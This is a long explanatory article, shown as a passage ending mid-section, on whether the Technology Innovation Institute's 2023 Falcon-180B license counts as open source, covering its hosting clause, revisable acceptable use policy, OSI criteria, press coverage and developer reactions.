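# Was TII's Falcon-180B license open source? The 2023 debate

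## What did TII release, and did it call Falcon-180B open source?

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the applied research arm of the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council, released the large language model Falcon-180B on 6 September 2023. Anyone could download it for free after accepting a license that TII had written for it. The license lets most businesses use the model without paying, but companies need TII's permission to sell shared access to it, and certain uses are forbidden for all users. Many news reports called the model open source, while TII mostly called it "open access".

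For software, "open source" has a fairly settled meaning. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US non-profit, maintains the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria, and approves licenses that meet them. Among other things, these licenses may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavor. Apache 2.0 is an approved license and permits any use, including commercial hosting. But the OSI cannot stop people from using the phrase loosely. Maffulli (2023), in *Query on "delayed open source" licensing*, a message to an OSI mailing list, described the organisation's authority as "a soft power, more carrots than sticks". No comparable body defines "open access" for AI models. The term comes from academic publishing, where it refers to papers that anyone can read for free, and AI developers have never agreed on what it should mean for a model.

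The older vocabulary fits language models badly because a user needs a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, more than source code to run it. Falcon-180B has 180 billion weights. Weights that the public can download are usually called "open weights", whatever the license allows. Epoch AI's *Falcon-180B*, an entry in the research group's database of models, uses this term, which is the safest description of what TII released. The license makes a similar distinction. It counts training datasets as "Source" form and a trained model as "Object" form, and it describes the initial release of Falcon-180B as "in Object form only". TII did publish part of its web dataset, an extract of 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but it trained the model on 3.5 trillion tokens.

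### The royalty on Falcon-40B

Before releasing Falcon-180B, TII had already called a smaller model, Falcon-40B, open source. It unveiled Falcon in March 2023 and released the weights of the 40-billion-parameter model on 25 May. The Abu Dhabi Media Office titled its announcement *Technology Innovation Institute launches open source Falcon 40B AI model for research*. Faisal Al Bannai, the secretary general of ATRC, called "making Falcon 40B open source" a critical milestone. TII also wrote on X, in a post that Fast Company Middle East reproduced, that the model "is now open source for research and commercial use".

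TII (2023) based the Falcon LLM License of May 2023 on the text of Apache 2.0 and added a section on commercial use, defined as any use that could reasonably be expected to produce directly attributable revenue. A business had to apply to TII in writing before using the model commercially. If TII agreed, it set a royalty rate, by default 10%, and the business had to report each year all revenue attributable directly or indirectly to the model. The first $1 million was exempt, so a company that earned $3 million from Falcon-40B in a year would have paid 10% of the remaining $2 million, or $200,000. Businesses that earned too little to owe royalties still needed permission. Because the license required TII's consent for commercial use, it was not open source by the OSI's definition.

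The arrangement lasted less than a week. On 31 May, TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) announced the model's move to Apache 2.0 "in response to global demand for inclusive access to AI". This gave Falcon-40B an open source license in the strict sense. TII called the model open source both before and after it dropped the charge for commercial use, so in May 2023 it was not using the term as the OSI does.

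In a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, someone complained about TII "pretending to have 'Open Source'". The forum index dates the thread, which has three replies, to 22 January 2025, about twenty months after TII gave up the royalty and switched to Apache 2.0. The thread quotes the abandoned license that TII (2023) wrote for its first Falcon models, not the Falcon-180B license. It shows that the May 2023 license still annoyed people long afterwards, but it is not evidence of why TII dropped that license.

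The May license covered only a named list of models, the largest of which was Falcon-40B, so Falcon-180B needed its own terms. TII modified the Apache 2.0 text, as it had in May, instead of using it unchanged again. The new license had no royalty but included the conditions on hosting and acceptable use. The hosting condition matters more for Falcon-180B than it would for a small model, because running it at a reasonable speed takes about 400 gigabytes of memory, and few people own machines with that much.

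### TII's own words for Falcon-180B

TII's press release of 6 September, *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces World’s Most Powerful Open LLM* (2023), offered Falcon-180B "as an open access model for research and commercial purposes". The next paragraph describes Falcon-40B as "an open source AI model". The difference is unlikely to be a mistake, because the two phrases are so close together and each suits the license of the model it describes. Whoever drafted the release seems to have known that the new license did not qualify as open source.

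Other parts of the release blur the distinction. TII ranked the model against "closed source" rivals such as GPT-4, which suggests that Falcon-180B was open source by contrast. It described the new license as "based upon Apache 2.0" without saying what it had changed. It also quoted Al Bannai on ATRC's resolve "to collaborate and contribute to the open source community". Strictly, that quote describes ATRC's intentions and not the model's license, but most readers would take the contribution to be Falcon-180B, since the release was announcing it.

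In the model card, the technical notes published with the download on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, TII called Falcon-180B "the best open-access model currently available" and advertised "a permissive license allowing for commercial use". Programmers use "permissive" for open source licenses with very few conditions, such as Apache 2.0. TII had used the word that way on 31 May, when it wrote of "the permissive Apache 2.0 software license". In September it applied the word to a license that requires separate consent for one line of business. The word is defensible in everyday English, since most companies can build on the model for free, but to a developer it suggests more than the license grants. The card does name the license and the acceptable use policy, and users must agree to both before downloading the files.

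Both Falcon licenses open with nearly identical introductory notes. In May, TII asked readers to take care because the license "is different to other 'open source' licenses you may have encountered previously". The September version, which TII (2024) keeps on its terms page below the license of a later model, replaces "open source" with "open access". The word "other" implies that TII counted the royalty-bearing May license as open source and the September license as open access. The change seems deliberate, but TII has not explained it. The reason may have been a lawyer's caution, criticism of the May license or a wish to match the press release.

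The institute's researchers were less careful. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli et al., 2023), the technical paper that followed in November, states in its abstract that all three Falcon models, with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters, are released "under a permissive license". Its table comparing the models lists "Apache 2.0" for the smaller two and "Responsible use license" for Falcon-180B. The model card in the appendix gives the TII license's proper name and adds that it comes "with restrictions related to responsible use". That phrase adequately describes the acceptable use policy but not the hosting clause, which protects a commercial interest and has little to do with responsibility. A cloud company would not learn from the abstract, table and appendix that it needed TII's permission.

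The same paper also comes close to calling Falcon-180B open source. One figure compares open and closed models by the computation used to train them, measured in petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations a second for a day). The caption says models above 10,000 petaflop-days "remain rare for open-source". Falcon-40B took 2,800 and Falcon-180B took 43,500, so Falcon-180B is the only Falcon model that could belong to that rare group. The caption does not name it, though, and appears to use "open" and "open-source" as synonyms without regard to licenses, so this is weak evidence that TII considered the model open source.

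TII's websites keep to the launch wording. The product page, TII's *Falcon 180B*, mentions "Open Large Language Models" and research and commercial use. On the main Falcon site, TII says it decided "to open source or open access all our Falcon models", treating the two labels as alternatives, and that it launched Falcon-180B "as an open access model". The passage must be old, since it calls Falcon-180B the latest model, but it was still there in late 2026. Elsewhere on the site, TII explains the hosting restriction in plain language and answers questions for businesses, which is more than it did in the press release.

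TII did not directly call Falcon-180B open source in any of these texts. The clearest official statement that it was came from another arm of the Abu Dhabi government. On 30 November 2023, the Department of Government Enablement (2023) announced that its public services platform would try out the Falcon models through AI71, a company that ATRC had just founded. The department wrote that Falcon-180B "is open-source and royalty-free with weights" and, in the same sentence, that it was "based on the Apache 2.0 license", which makes a license adapted from Apache sound very like Apache itself. Although this was the department's statement and not TII's, TII's parent, ATRC, very likely knew about the text, since it was a party to the deal and its director general supplied a quotation.

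TII's later publicity also used "open source" more loosely, though only about the Falcon family as a whole. In February 2024, TII promised $300 million for open source AI projects, "commencing with TII's powerful homegrown Falcon AI models" (*UAE’s Technology Innovation Institute Launches ‘Falcon Foundation’ to Champion Open-sourcing of Generative*, 2024). The announcement did not mention Falcon-180B, but a reader who knew it was the largest of those models would probably have assumed it was included.

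### How the press reported it

Journalists mostly called the model open source without waiting for official encouragement. Arab News' *Abu Dhabi research center launches Falcon 180B model to boost generative AI* (2023), published the day after the launch, uses both terms. The model is "open access" in the body of the article, as in TII's statement, but a "model to be offered as open source for research, commercial use" in the summary points at the top, which are all that many people read. The rest of that phrase is practically TII's own, so an editor most likely replaced an unfamiliar term with a familiar one. The article also quotes Al Bannai's remark about the open source community, which would have made the change look harmless.

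*“Llama Killer” Falcon 180B Shows Open-Source AI is Done Playing Catch-Up*, an article on the technology site Techopedia, based its argument on the open source label. It called the model the largest open source language model to date, credited such models with "complete transparency", and quoted Al Bannai in support. It preferred the acceptable use policy's four short prohibitions to OpenAI's list of fourteen. It did not mention the hosting clause or discuss whether a binding list of prohibitions might itself disqualify a license from being open source.

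Some publications called Falcon-180B open source while also warning readers about its license. Analytics India Magazine's *UAE Unveils GPT-4's New Rival, Falcon 180B* called it the largest open source language model, citing an "official blog post" without naming its publisher. It also warned that commercial use was allowed only "under very restrictive conditions" that excluded hosting, and judged the model less friendly to business than the earlier Falcons. The Decoder's *Falcon 180B open-source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023) used "open-source" in its headline and advised readers to look closely at the license. The Decoder had done the same in May, when it reported the 10% royalty under the heading "Available as open source, but commercial use can get expensive". These writers evidently used "open source" to mean that people could download the model, and treated license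 restrictions as a separate matter.

*Abu Dhabi's TII launches Falcon 180B model to boost generative AI development* (Sharma, 2023) appeared on launch day in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. It followed the press release closely, calling Falcon-180B an "open access model" but the earlier Falcon-40B "open-source".

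## Does the license meet the Open Source Definition?

The Falcon-180B license does not meet the Open Source Definition. Under the OSI's reading of its own criteria, either the hosting condition or the acceptable use policy would disqualify it.

### What the license grants and requires

Section 2 of TII's *Falcon 180B TII License Version 1.0* (2023) gives every user a perpetual, worldwide and irrevocable copyright license to copy the model, adapt it and pass on the results. Only companies that obtain a separate hosting license owe royalties. Section 3 adds a patent license, which a user loses by suing over patents in the model. "Irrevocable" suggests that TII cannot withdraw the license from users who follow its terms. The grant is "subject to" those terms, so users who break them do not have the same protection.

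Under Section 4.1, anyone who passes on Falcon-180B, or a version they have fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose), must include the acceptable use policy and the hosting restrictions as enforceable terms in any agreement that governs its use. A law firm that fine-tuned the model on Arabic contracts could therefore publish its version, but not under Apache 2.0 alone.

Paragraph 4.1(b) of the license mistakenly refers to the hosting restrictions "as set out in Section 8". Section 8 deals with trademarks, and the hosting terms are in section 9. The number is probably left over from a draft with one fewer section. The mistake is unlikely to help anyone escape the hosting terms, because no other section deals with hosting, distributors must hand over a copy of the whole license, and section 9 explicitly covers adapted versions.

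Section 5.1 requires users to follow the acceptable use policy, which TII can revise, and makes them responsible for people who use the model on their behalf. Section 5.2 extends the policy to the model's output, so users may not adapt text that Falcon-180B has generated for a purpose the policy forbids.

Section 6 requires any public statement about an adapted version to mention prominently that it "is built using Falcon LLM technology from the Technology Innovation Institute". Users can ask for a different wording, and TII promises not to refuse or delay unreasonably, but it makes no such promise to companies that apply for permission to host the model.

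### Who needs TII's permission

Section 9.1 defines Hosting Use as offering third parties "shared instances or managed services" based on the model, through an API for inference or fine-tuning. An inference API lets customers send prompts over the internet to a model that someone else runs. Section 9.2 exempts "applications and integrated end user products" that use the model in the background. Under Sections 9.3 and 9.4, anyone else who wants to make Hosting Use of the model must apply to TII in writing and, if TII agrees, accept a separate license.

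Suppose an online shop fine-tunes Falcon-180B on its product manuals and puts a customer chatbot on its website. The chatbot is an end-user product, so section 9.2 applies. TII's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that companies may build applications on the model, make money from them and run them on their own or leased infrastructure. The shop needs no permission and pays no royalty, but it must follow the acceptable use policy and credit TII in public statements about its version of the model.

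TII also allows a bank that lacks suitable machines to rent servers from a cloud company and run its own copy for its staff. Its FAQ says that hosting providers may lease computing power to customers for a "dedicated instance", a copy that serves one customer. It is less clear whether the cloud company may also operate the copy and give the bank access through an API. The FAQ says that only shared instances are restricted, but section 9.1 of the license also mentions managed services. TII describes the FAQ as a simplification and refers readers to the license, so a careful cloud company would ask TII before offering this.

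The third case is a start-up that fine-tunes the model on medical texts, runs one copy on its servers and sells API access to many software developers. This is Hosting Use, so the start-up needs TII's permission. Section 9.1 covers fine-tuned versions too. TII may charge for the separate license, but the public license gives no price, deadline or criteria for a decision. Without TII's permission, the start-up could still sell a finished program that used the same model to draft letters for doctors.

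The start-up would need permission even if it charged nothing, because the definition in section 9.1 does not mention payment, although TII's FAQ refers to "monetizing direct access". The definition would also cover a university that offered other institutions a free shared API, and its lack of a payment condition matters to volunteer projects such as Petals.

### The hosting clause

The hosting clause most clearly fails criterion 6 of the OSI's *The Open Source Definition* (2006), under which no license may "restrict anyone from making use of the program in a specific field of endeavor". The OSI gives use in a business as an example, and selling access to a hosted model is a business. In *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), the OSI explains that it mainly wanted the criterion to stop "license traps" that keep open source from being used commercially.

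The license allows nearly all commercial uses, as the shop and the bank show, and is generous compared with the 10% royalty of May 2023. However, the criterion has no exception for small restrictions. This restriction is also not especially small, because Falcon-180B needs so much memory that many developers would have to use the model through somebody else's API, and TII decides who may offer one.

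The other criteria give weaker grounds for rejecting the clause:

- Criterion 1 protects the right to sell or give away software as part of a larger collection, without "a royalty or other fee for such sale". The start-up may sell copies of the model. Hosting involves no copies, since customers send prompts and receive text, so this criterion does not clearly apply.
- Criterion 5 forbids discrimination against "any person or group of persons". Cloud companies bear most of the burden of TII's clause, but it restricts an activity and applies to whoever carries it out. Amazon could use the model internally on the same terms as a bakery.
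- Criterion 7 requires that recipients get their rights without having to obtain an additional license. A hosting company does need one. Still, the OSI's notes describe this criterion as a safeguard against devices such as non-disclosure agreements, and TII gives every recipient the same public license.
- Criterion 10 rules out terms that depend on "any individual technology or style of interface". An API is a style of interface, so the literal wording fits TII's clause surprisingly well. But the OSI wrote this criterion against licenses that require a click to accept them, so it would be odd to rest the case on it.

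The credit sentence required by section 6 probably does not disqualify the license. None of the ten criteria forbids attribution, and according to the OSI's notes, users have a right to know who is responsible for their software. Having to include the sentence in "any public statement" about an adapted model is a nuisance, though, especially in a short post.

Falcon-180B may also have failed criterion 2, which requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. TII's license defines "Source" in nearly the same words, so by TII's own definitions, a release that contained only the "Object" form lacked its source. But developers can change a model substantially by fine-tuning its weights, and in 2023 the OSI had not yet decided what the preferred form of an AI model was. The hosting clause would disqualify the license whatever the OSI decided.

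### The acceptable use policy

TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) has four items. Users may not violate any applicable law or regulation. They may not use the model to exploit or harm "minors and/or living beings", or to produce or spread "verifiably false information with the purpose of harming others". The last item forbids them to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others".

Few people want a right to do these things with a language model, but TII's broad wording weakens the argument that harassment is not a "field of endeavor" in the way that genetic research is. Insects and cattle are living beings, so if TII applied the second item literally, ordinary businesses such as pest control companies and slaughterhouses would break it by planning their work with Falcon-180B. "Disparage" might cover a harsh restaurant review, although the words "otherwise harass" suggest that TII had abuse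 in mind.

The OSI objects to such policies even when their aims are good. It explained why in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, an article about Llama 2, which Meta had released in July 2023 with its own commercial limits and use policy. The OSI argued that nobody can know in advance what people will do with a technology, good or bad. It said Linux had spread into medical devices, airplanes and rockets because it had no such restrictions. It also wanted developers to be able to decide how to use a technology without having to deal with another party.

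The OSI rejected even a license term requiring users to obey the law, pointing out that laws differ between countries and some are unjust. Its older notes on criterion 5, which discuss export controls, likewise say that a license may remind users that they must obey the law but may not incorporate the legal restrictions itself. The distinction affects who can act against a user. If a newspaper breaks a censorship law while using software under Apache 2.0, the government can act against it. Under a license that also required obedience to that law, the software's owner could too.

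The OSI's article does not mention Falcon, so applying its argument to TII's policy is an inference, though a fairly direct one. The policy's first item requires users to obey local, national and international law. A newspaper that used Falcon-180B to summarize leaked documents would violate the license wherever publishing them was a crime, however strong the public interest. If a company worked in two countries, one could require it to keep records of its users' chats while the other required it to delete them. TII might never enforce the item in such cases, but users would have to rely on its restraint, which an open source license is supposed to make unnecessary.

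### The case for restricting use

Supporters of behavioral use restrictions, which are license terms that forbid certain harmful uses, cite the risks of general-purpose models. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) point out that people can easily use such a model for purposes its developers never intended, including deception and harassment. Legislators work slowly and write general rules, while a developer may know that a particular model is unsafe for a particular job. For example, a translation system that often makes mistakes may be fine for holiday reading but dangerous for medical records.

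They also argue that restrictions can lead to more sharing. A research team that cannot afford custom legal agreements often has to choose between releasing its work without restrictions and keeping it private. Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, give it a third option. In January 2024, RAIL licenses covered 24% of the roughly 174,000 licensed model repositories on Hugging Face, up from 1% in September 2022. By downloads, they ranked behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses.

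These figures show that developers like the licenses, but not that the licenses prevent harm. McDuff and colleagues, some of whom helped devise RAIL, interviewed only four people, all of whom had chosen such licenses. The restrictions are also hard to enforce on a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot see what people do with it on their own machines. They may still discourage respectable companies from careless uses, and they give the developer grounds to complain when misuse becomes public.

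Even on this more permissive view, the hosting clause is a problem for the Falcon-180B license. McDuff and colleagues use the name OpenRAIL for licenses that restrict harmful behavior but otherwise allow unlimited use, modification and distribution. TII's four prohibitions would fit that description, and McDuff and colleagues say Falcon's list is shorter than those of several other licenses. The hosting clause would not fit, because it forbids a harmless activity for commercial reasons.

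In *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023), an opinion piece for the European think tank Open Future, Alek Tarkowski called behavioral restrictions "a vital licensing innovation" and found the limits on competition more controversial. He nevertheless concluded that both kinds of restriction break the Open Source Definition. One can therefore approve of TII's rule against harassment and still object to calling the license open source.

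Some people would rather change the definition. The OSI's *Open Source AI Definition*, a weekly update from June 2024, summarizes a forum discussion in which one participant wanted RAIL licenses to count towards openness. He wrote that providers and users should not be free "to create oil spills in our information landscape". Maffulli, the OSI's executive director at the time, replied that the definition would remain binary. A scale of openness would describe Falcon-180B more fully, since its license is much freer than a closed model's terms. But a binary label lets developers rely on certain permissions before they read the license.

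### The OSI's test of Falcon

The OSI came closest to a verdict on Falcon while preparing its Open Source AI Definition, which adapts the principles of open source software to AI and was released in October 2024. Under this definition, users must be free to use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission", and to study, modify and share it. Developers must also provide the trained weights, the code used to prepare the data and train the system, and the training data that they can legally share. The Falcon-180B license would not meet the first requirement, because the policy excludes some purposes and the hosting clause requires permission.

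Volunteers tested drafts of the definition on 13 AI systems, mostly in May 2024. The OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists Falcon, along with the language models BLOOM and StarCoder2, among systems that "would probably pass if they changed their licenses/legal terms". *What is Open Source AI*, a set of slides by Maffulli (2025), repeats the grouping with the note "If they change their agreements". The full list in the OSI's final report to its board omits the word "probably", but the report's summary names only BLOOM and StarCoder2, not Falcon.

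The OSI did not specify which Falcon it meant. Falcon-40B's weights had been under Apache 2.0, an approved license, since May 2023. The remark about legal terms therefore makes more sense for Falcon-180B, which was still TII's largest model when the OSI listed "Falcon" in its call for volunteers on 6 May 2024. But the reviewers may have looked at several versions, or at the terms for a dataset or some code. The versions are easy to confuse. McDuff and colleagues, for example, attribute use restrictions to "FALCON" but cite a paper about Falcon-40B.

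The published accounts do not identify the documents behind the result either. The reviewers were Casey Valk of the software company Nutanix and Jean-Pierre Lorre of the French company LINAGORA. They had to find a license, paper or other document for each required component and judge whether it granted the four freedoms. According to the OSI's *Initial Report on Definition Validation*, TII did not take part, and most reviews had many blanks because volunteers could not find the documents. Reviewers of another model told the OSI they did not feel equipped to judge whether terms for anything other than software conformed to the Open Source Definition.

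To meet the definition, TII would probably have had to publish more material as well as remove its restrictions. The definition requires training code, and the initial release of Falcon-180B did not include anything from the license's "Source" category, which covers software source code.

The OSI called the results part of a learning process and "not certifications of any kind", and said it would keep reviewing legal documents rather than individual AI systems.

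## How did Hugging Face and developers respond?

Hugging Face, which hosted the model for download, welcomed Falcon-180B but warned businesses about its license in a blog post, *Spread Your Wings: Falcon 180B is here* (2023). The database company Pinecone credits the post to Schmid, Sanseviero, Cuenca, von Werra and Launay. According to the post, companies could use the model commercially, but only under "very restrictive conditions" that excluded any "hosting use". Analytics India Magazine repeated the warning almost as if it were its own. In *Falcon 180B: A New Leader in Open LLMs Emerges*, on the news site Maginative, McKay quoted the phrase "very restrictive conditions" without naming a source.

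The warning came partly from inside the project. TII's model card lists a Julien Launay among the researchers behind Falcon. The card also recommends Hugging Face's "great blogpost" a few lines before it calls the license "permissive", but the linked post describes the license in nearly the opposite way.

### Was the license "very restrictive"?

The Technology Innovation Institute lets most businesses use the model in internal tools and sell products built on it without asking permission or paying a royalty, so calling the license "very restrictive" is an exaggeration in their case.

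The license uses "hosting use" to mean offering third parties shared or managed access through an API, but someone who had not read it could also mistake the term for a ban on putting the model on a server. McKay thought the limitation might affect "cloud-based businesses", but that description is too broad because a company can run all its software in the cloud without selling anyone access to a model.

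The phrase is fair for companies that do sell such access. Tarkowski, writing for Open Future, called them a "narrow, but crucial category of commercial users". Hugging Face was one of them because it ran its own inference API, and this may have influenced its choice of words. The post's readers would also have been comparing the new license with Falcon-40B's Apache 2.0, which has no such conditions.

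### Objections on the discussion pages

Hugging Face gives every model a page where users can ask questions and complain. Three of the earliest threads about Falcon-180B concerned its license. In mid-2026, the page listed 27 threads, four of which had titles about licensing or permission. Most of the others dealt with practical matters such as memory and access. One user thanked TII for a release that was "exciting for open source" and received seven upvotes. The comments are few and come from people who chose to post, so they cannot show what most developers thought.

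wrh00, in *What are the key differences between "Falcon-180B TII license" and Apache 2.0*, congratulated TII and asked what the modified license meant and why TII had wanted it. Someone replied that Apache 2.0 was an open source license, while TII's was "a custom proprietary EULA". An EULA, or end-user license agreement, is the contract that people usually click through when they install commercial software. The reply was right that TII had written its own terms and kept some control over the model. But a typical EULA forbids customers to modify a program or pass on copies, and TII's license allows both, so the comparison makes the license sound harsher than it is.

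Another commenter in the thread questioned whether the model was worth the trouble, saying it was only a few percentage points ahead of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. When compressed, Llama 2 took up 42 gigabytes and fitted on one professional graphics card, while Falcon-180B still needed 320 gigabytes. Developers have less reason to accept unfamiliar license terms when they have an alternative that is easier to run, although Llama 2's license had commercial limits too.

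In *Falcon 40B license vs 180B*, the user cmp-nct asked whether TII was allowed to change licenses, reasoning that if Falcon-180B was based on Falcon-40B, it should also be under Apache 2.0. The user found it "quite disappointing" that TII had returned to restrictive licensing after the success of its open source models. The Decoder also described Falcon-180B as based on Falcon-40B, so the user's assumption was understandable.

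Someone explained in a reply why there was no conflict. Some licenses, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), are "copyleft": anyone who distributes an adapted version must do so under the same license. Apache 2.0 has no such rule, so anyone could have adapted Falcon-40B and released the result under different terms. TII also owned both models, and owners do not need permission to use their own work. TII could not take back the Apache license it had already granted for Falcon-40B, but it did not have to release its next model under the same license. The same person agreed that Falcon-180B was not open source and added, "I wish it were."

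In the title of a less prominent thread, a user asked whether someone could use Falcon-180B to generate training data, train a new model on that data and release the model under Apache 2.0. The license does not clearly answer this. Section 5.2 rules it out only for purposes that the acceptable use policy forbids. For permitted purposes, the answer depends on whether the new model counts as a "Derivative Work". The license defines this as something "based on (or derived from)" Falcon-180B and does not mention models trained on its output. If the new model counts, its developer must pass on TII's restrictions and cannot use Apache 2.0 alone.

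### Can TII change the rules later?

Users in both of the longer threads complained that TII can revise the acceptable use policy whenever it likes. This is the most serious practical objection, because a company that finds the four prohibitions harmless cannot be sure they will stay the same.

The license defines the acceptable use policy as "the latest version from time to time" on the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) website. Under section 5.1, users must comply with the policy "at all times", and under section 5.3 they must monitor the web address for updates. Users therefore cannot keep to the version they accepted when they downloaded the model. TII does not have to notify them or give them time to adjust, and the license does not limit what TII may add.

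Suppose an advertising agency uses Falcon-180B to write casino advertisements where that is legal. If TII added a line against promoting gambling to its use policy, the agency would have to stop, even if it had downloaded the weights years earlier. The "irrevocable" grant in section 2.1 would not help it much, because the grant is subject to the license's terms, which include the policy that TII can rewrite.

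A commenter in wrh00's thread took this to mean that TII could take away a user's license for any reason and without warning. An analysis by the chatbot GPT-4, which the commenter had pasted in, was more cautious. It said that the license did not explicitly let a policy change cancel existing rights, but that a user who broke the new policy might face a claim for breach. GPT-4's reading is closer to the text. To end one company's license, TII would have to forbid something the company does, and the prohibition would apply to every other user as well.

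Commenters in the two threads also imagined different ways for TII to make money from the clause. The one who had consulted GPT-4 suspected that TII might bring back royalties once people were comfortable with the model. That would be difficult, because a fee written into the policy would contradict Section 2.2 of the license, which makes use "royalty free and without charge" for everyone except approved hosting companies. A commenter in *Falcon 40B license vs 180B* feared that TII could add one line to the policy to shut down a successful business and make it pay. This is harder to rule out, because TII could, for instance, prohibit a line of business and then sell exemptions under separate agreements. The commenter considered this worse than the first Falcon-40B license. Under that license's royalty, a company at least knew what TII wanted before it started.

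It is unclear what would happen to the casino agency if it ignored the new line. Under the license, a user who sues over patents in the model loses the patent license, but there is no equivalent rule for breaking the acceptable use policy. A court might treat compliance as a condition of the copyright license, in which case the agency would infringe TII's copyright by continuing to use the model. Or it might treat compliance as a contractual promise, in which case TII could claim compensation but the license would survive. The words "subject to" favor the first reading, but the agency could cite the word "irrevocable" and the lack of a termination rule in its defense. The license does not specify which country's law applies, and courts in some countries may be reluctant to enforce a one-sided change that looks arbitrary.

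Distributors must include the policy's restrictions in their own agreements. A distributor that copied the four prohibitions in 2023 might have to amend those agreements if TII updates the policy. Linking to TII's page would be safer, but the distributor's customers would then also be accepting any future changes to the policy.

So far, TII does not seem to have used this power. An early copy of TII's policy on Hugging Face contains the same four prohibitions as the version on TII's site in July 2026, and both are dated September 2023. This makes the commenters' worst fears look less likely, but TII could still use the power, and a company planning to depend on the model for years would have to consider that risk.

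### Petals and the unreachable address

The hosting clause caused a problem on launch day for Petals, a non-commercial research project. Petals divides the work of running a model among many volunteers' machines so that people can use models too large for their own computers, such as Falcon-180B.

In its release notes that day, Petals announced that its software supported Falcon-180B and that its chatbot app was running the chat version at about two tokens per second. But it withheld the Python interface that normally lets programmers run and fine-tune a model from their own code, because it was "not clear" whether the license allowed it, and it was waiting for TII to clarify. Falcon-40B, under Apache 2.0, was available through the same software without this delay.

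The distinction Petals drew between its chatbot and its Python interface follows the license closely. The license exempts end-user products such as the chatbot, but the interface gives other people direct access to a shared copy of the model, which looks like Hosting Use. In *The email from the license seems unreachable*, justheuristic wrote on Hugging Face that the interface was open source and non-commercial but could "theoretically fall under" the hosting clause. The developer thanked TII for "a great step towards open science" and asked whether Petals could use the model.

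Petals had already tried to request permission by email. justheuristic reported that messages sent from all the major email services to TII's address for hosting applications came back with an error. If so, applicants could not use the only method the license provides for getting permission, at least for a while. The license has no provision for going ahead if TII doesn't respond.

TII does not appear to have answered in public. The thread had no reply in September 2025, and Hugging Face's list of discussions still showed none in mid-2026, although the post had seven upvotes. TII may have fixed the address or written to Petals privately. TII's FAQ suggests that the restriction applies to companies that charge for access, which Petals did not. But the license itself makes no exception for free services, so Petals, a volunteer project without a legal department, had good reason to be careful.

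### Hugging Face's own hosting restriction

Weeks before it warned about TII's terms, Hugging Face had adopted a similar restriction for Text Generation Inference (TGI), its software for running language models efficiently for many users at once. TII's model card recommends TGI for Falcon-180B because the model is too large for Hugging Face's more basic tools to handle easily. In July 2023, Hugging Face moved TGI from Apache 2.0 to the Hugging Face Optimized Inference License (HFOIL), starting with version 1.0.

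*Text-Generation-Inference v1.0+ new license*, by OlivierDehaene, announced Hugging Face's change to a new license, HFOIL. Anyone who wanted to sell a hosted or managed service built on the new version would need a separate agreement. The announcement said that this restriction made HFOIL "not a true open source license". A public database of software licenses likewise classifies HFOIL as "source-available", meaning that people can read the code but do not have all the freedoms of open source.

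Hugging Face made the change for commercial reasons, as TGI had become a crucial part of services it sold and of products from partners such as Amazon and IBM. OlivierDehaene distinguished TGI from the company's community projects, which would remain open source, and said the change would not affect the "overwhelming majority" of users. TII could have made a similar argument about its hosting clause, but Hugging Face called TII's conditions "very restrictive".

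Unlike TII's license, HFOIL applied to services that people sold, and Hugging Face explicitly exempted research and personal use. It would therefore have posed little risk to a project like Petals. Earlier versions of TGI also stayed under Apache 2.0. But in September 2023, a cloud company that followed TII's advice and sold shared access to Falcon-180B through the latest TGI would have needed permission from both TII and Hugging Face.

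DeepInfra, a company that sells access to hosted models, rejected the new TGI license. On 9 August 2023, Borisov (2023) announced in *Fork of Text Generation Inference* that the company would maintain its own version, or fork, based on the Apache-licensed code. Borisov complained that developers invest time in an open source project and build products around it, only for the owner to change the license once the project is popular. He cited MongoDB and ElasticSearch as earlier examples.

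DeepInfra could do this because Hugging Face could not withdraw the old license. Developers who disliked TII's terms did not have a similar option, because TII had never released Falcon-180B under Apache 2.0. They could only use a different model, such as Falcon-40B. Falcon-180B was new and had no earlier license, so Borisov's complaint about changing licenses does not strictly apply to it. But its users face a similar risk, because section 5.3 allows the permitted uses to change after they have built something on the model.

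Hugging Face dropped its restriction after about nine months. On 8 April 2024, its co-founder Julien Chaumond announced that TGI was "fully open-source again" under Apache 2.0 (julien-c, 2024). In an explanation quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2024), Chaumond said the company had wanted to stop firms with "bigger means than we do" from hosting exact copies of its cloud services. But he said the license had not brought in extra business by itself, and had made outside contributions harder because any departure from standard licenses creates legal uncertainty.

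Chaumond was talking about software that outsiders help to write, but TII did not depend on outside programmers. It may also have earned money from hosting agreements, which it has not disclosed. His point about legal uncertainty applies better to Falcon-180B, since Petals held back a feature because its developers could not tell what the license meant.

A month after Hugging Face's reversal, TII released a much smaller model, Falcon 2 11B, under a license without a hosting clause. There is no evidence that the reversal led to this change, and a hosting restriction is less useful to TII when many people can run the model themselves. TII kept the hosting clause for Falcon-180B and copied section 5.3 word for word into the new license.

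## Was this open-washing, as critics said of Meta's Llama 2?

Open-washing means presenting a product as more open than it is to gain the credit that openness brings. The charge fits Meta's Llama 2 better than Falcon-180B, because Meta called its license "open source" when it did not qualify. TII mostly avoided the term, but it still made its model sound more open than it was.

### The dispute over Llama 2

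Meta called Llama 2 open source when it launched the model with Microsoft in July 2023, about seven weeks before TII released Falcon-180B. The license required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get special permission. It also barred everyone from using the model to train or improve other language models.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) was pleased that Meta had made a powerful model easier to get. But it accused the company of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions", and asked it to correct its description of Llama 2 as open source. The OSI objected to the limit on commercial use and to Meta's use policy, which ruled out whole areas of work, such as critical infrastructure and regulated drugs.

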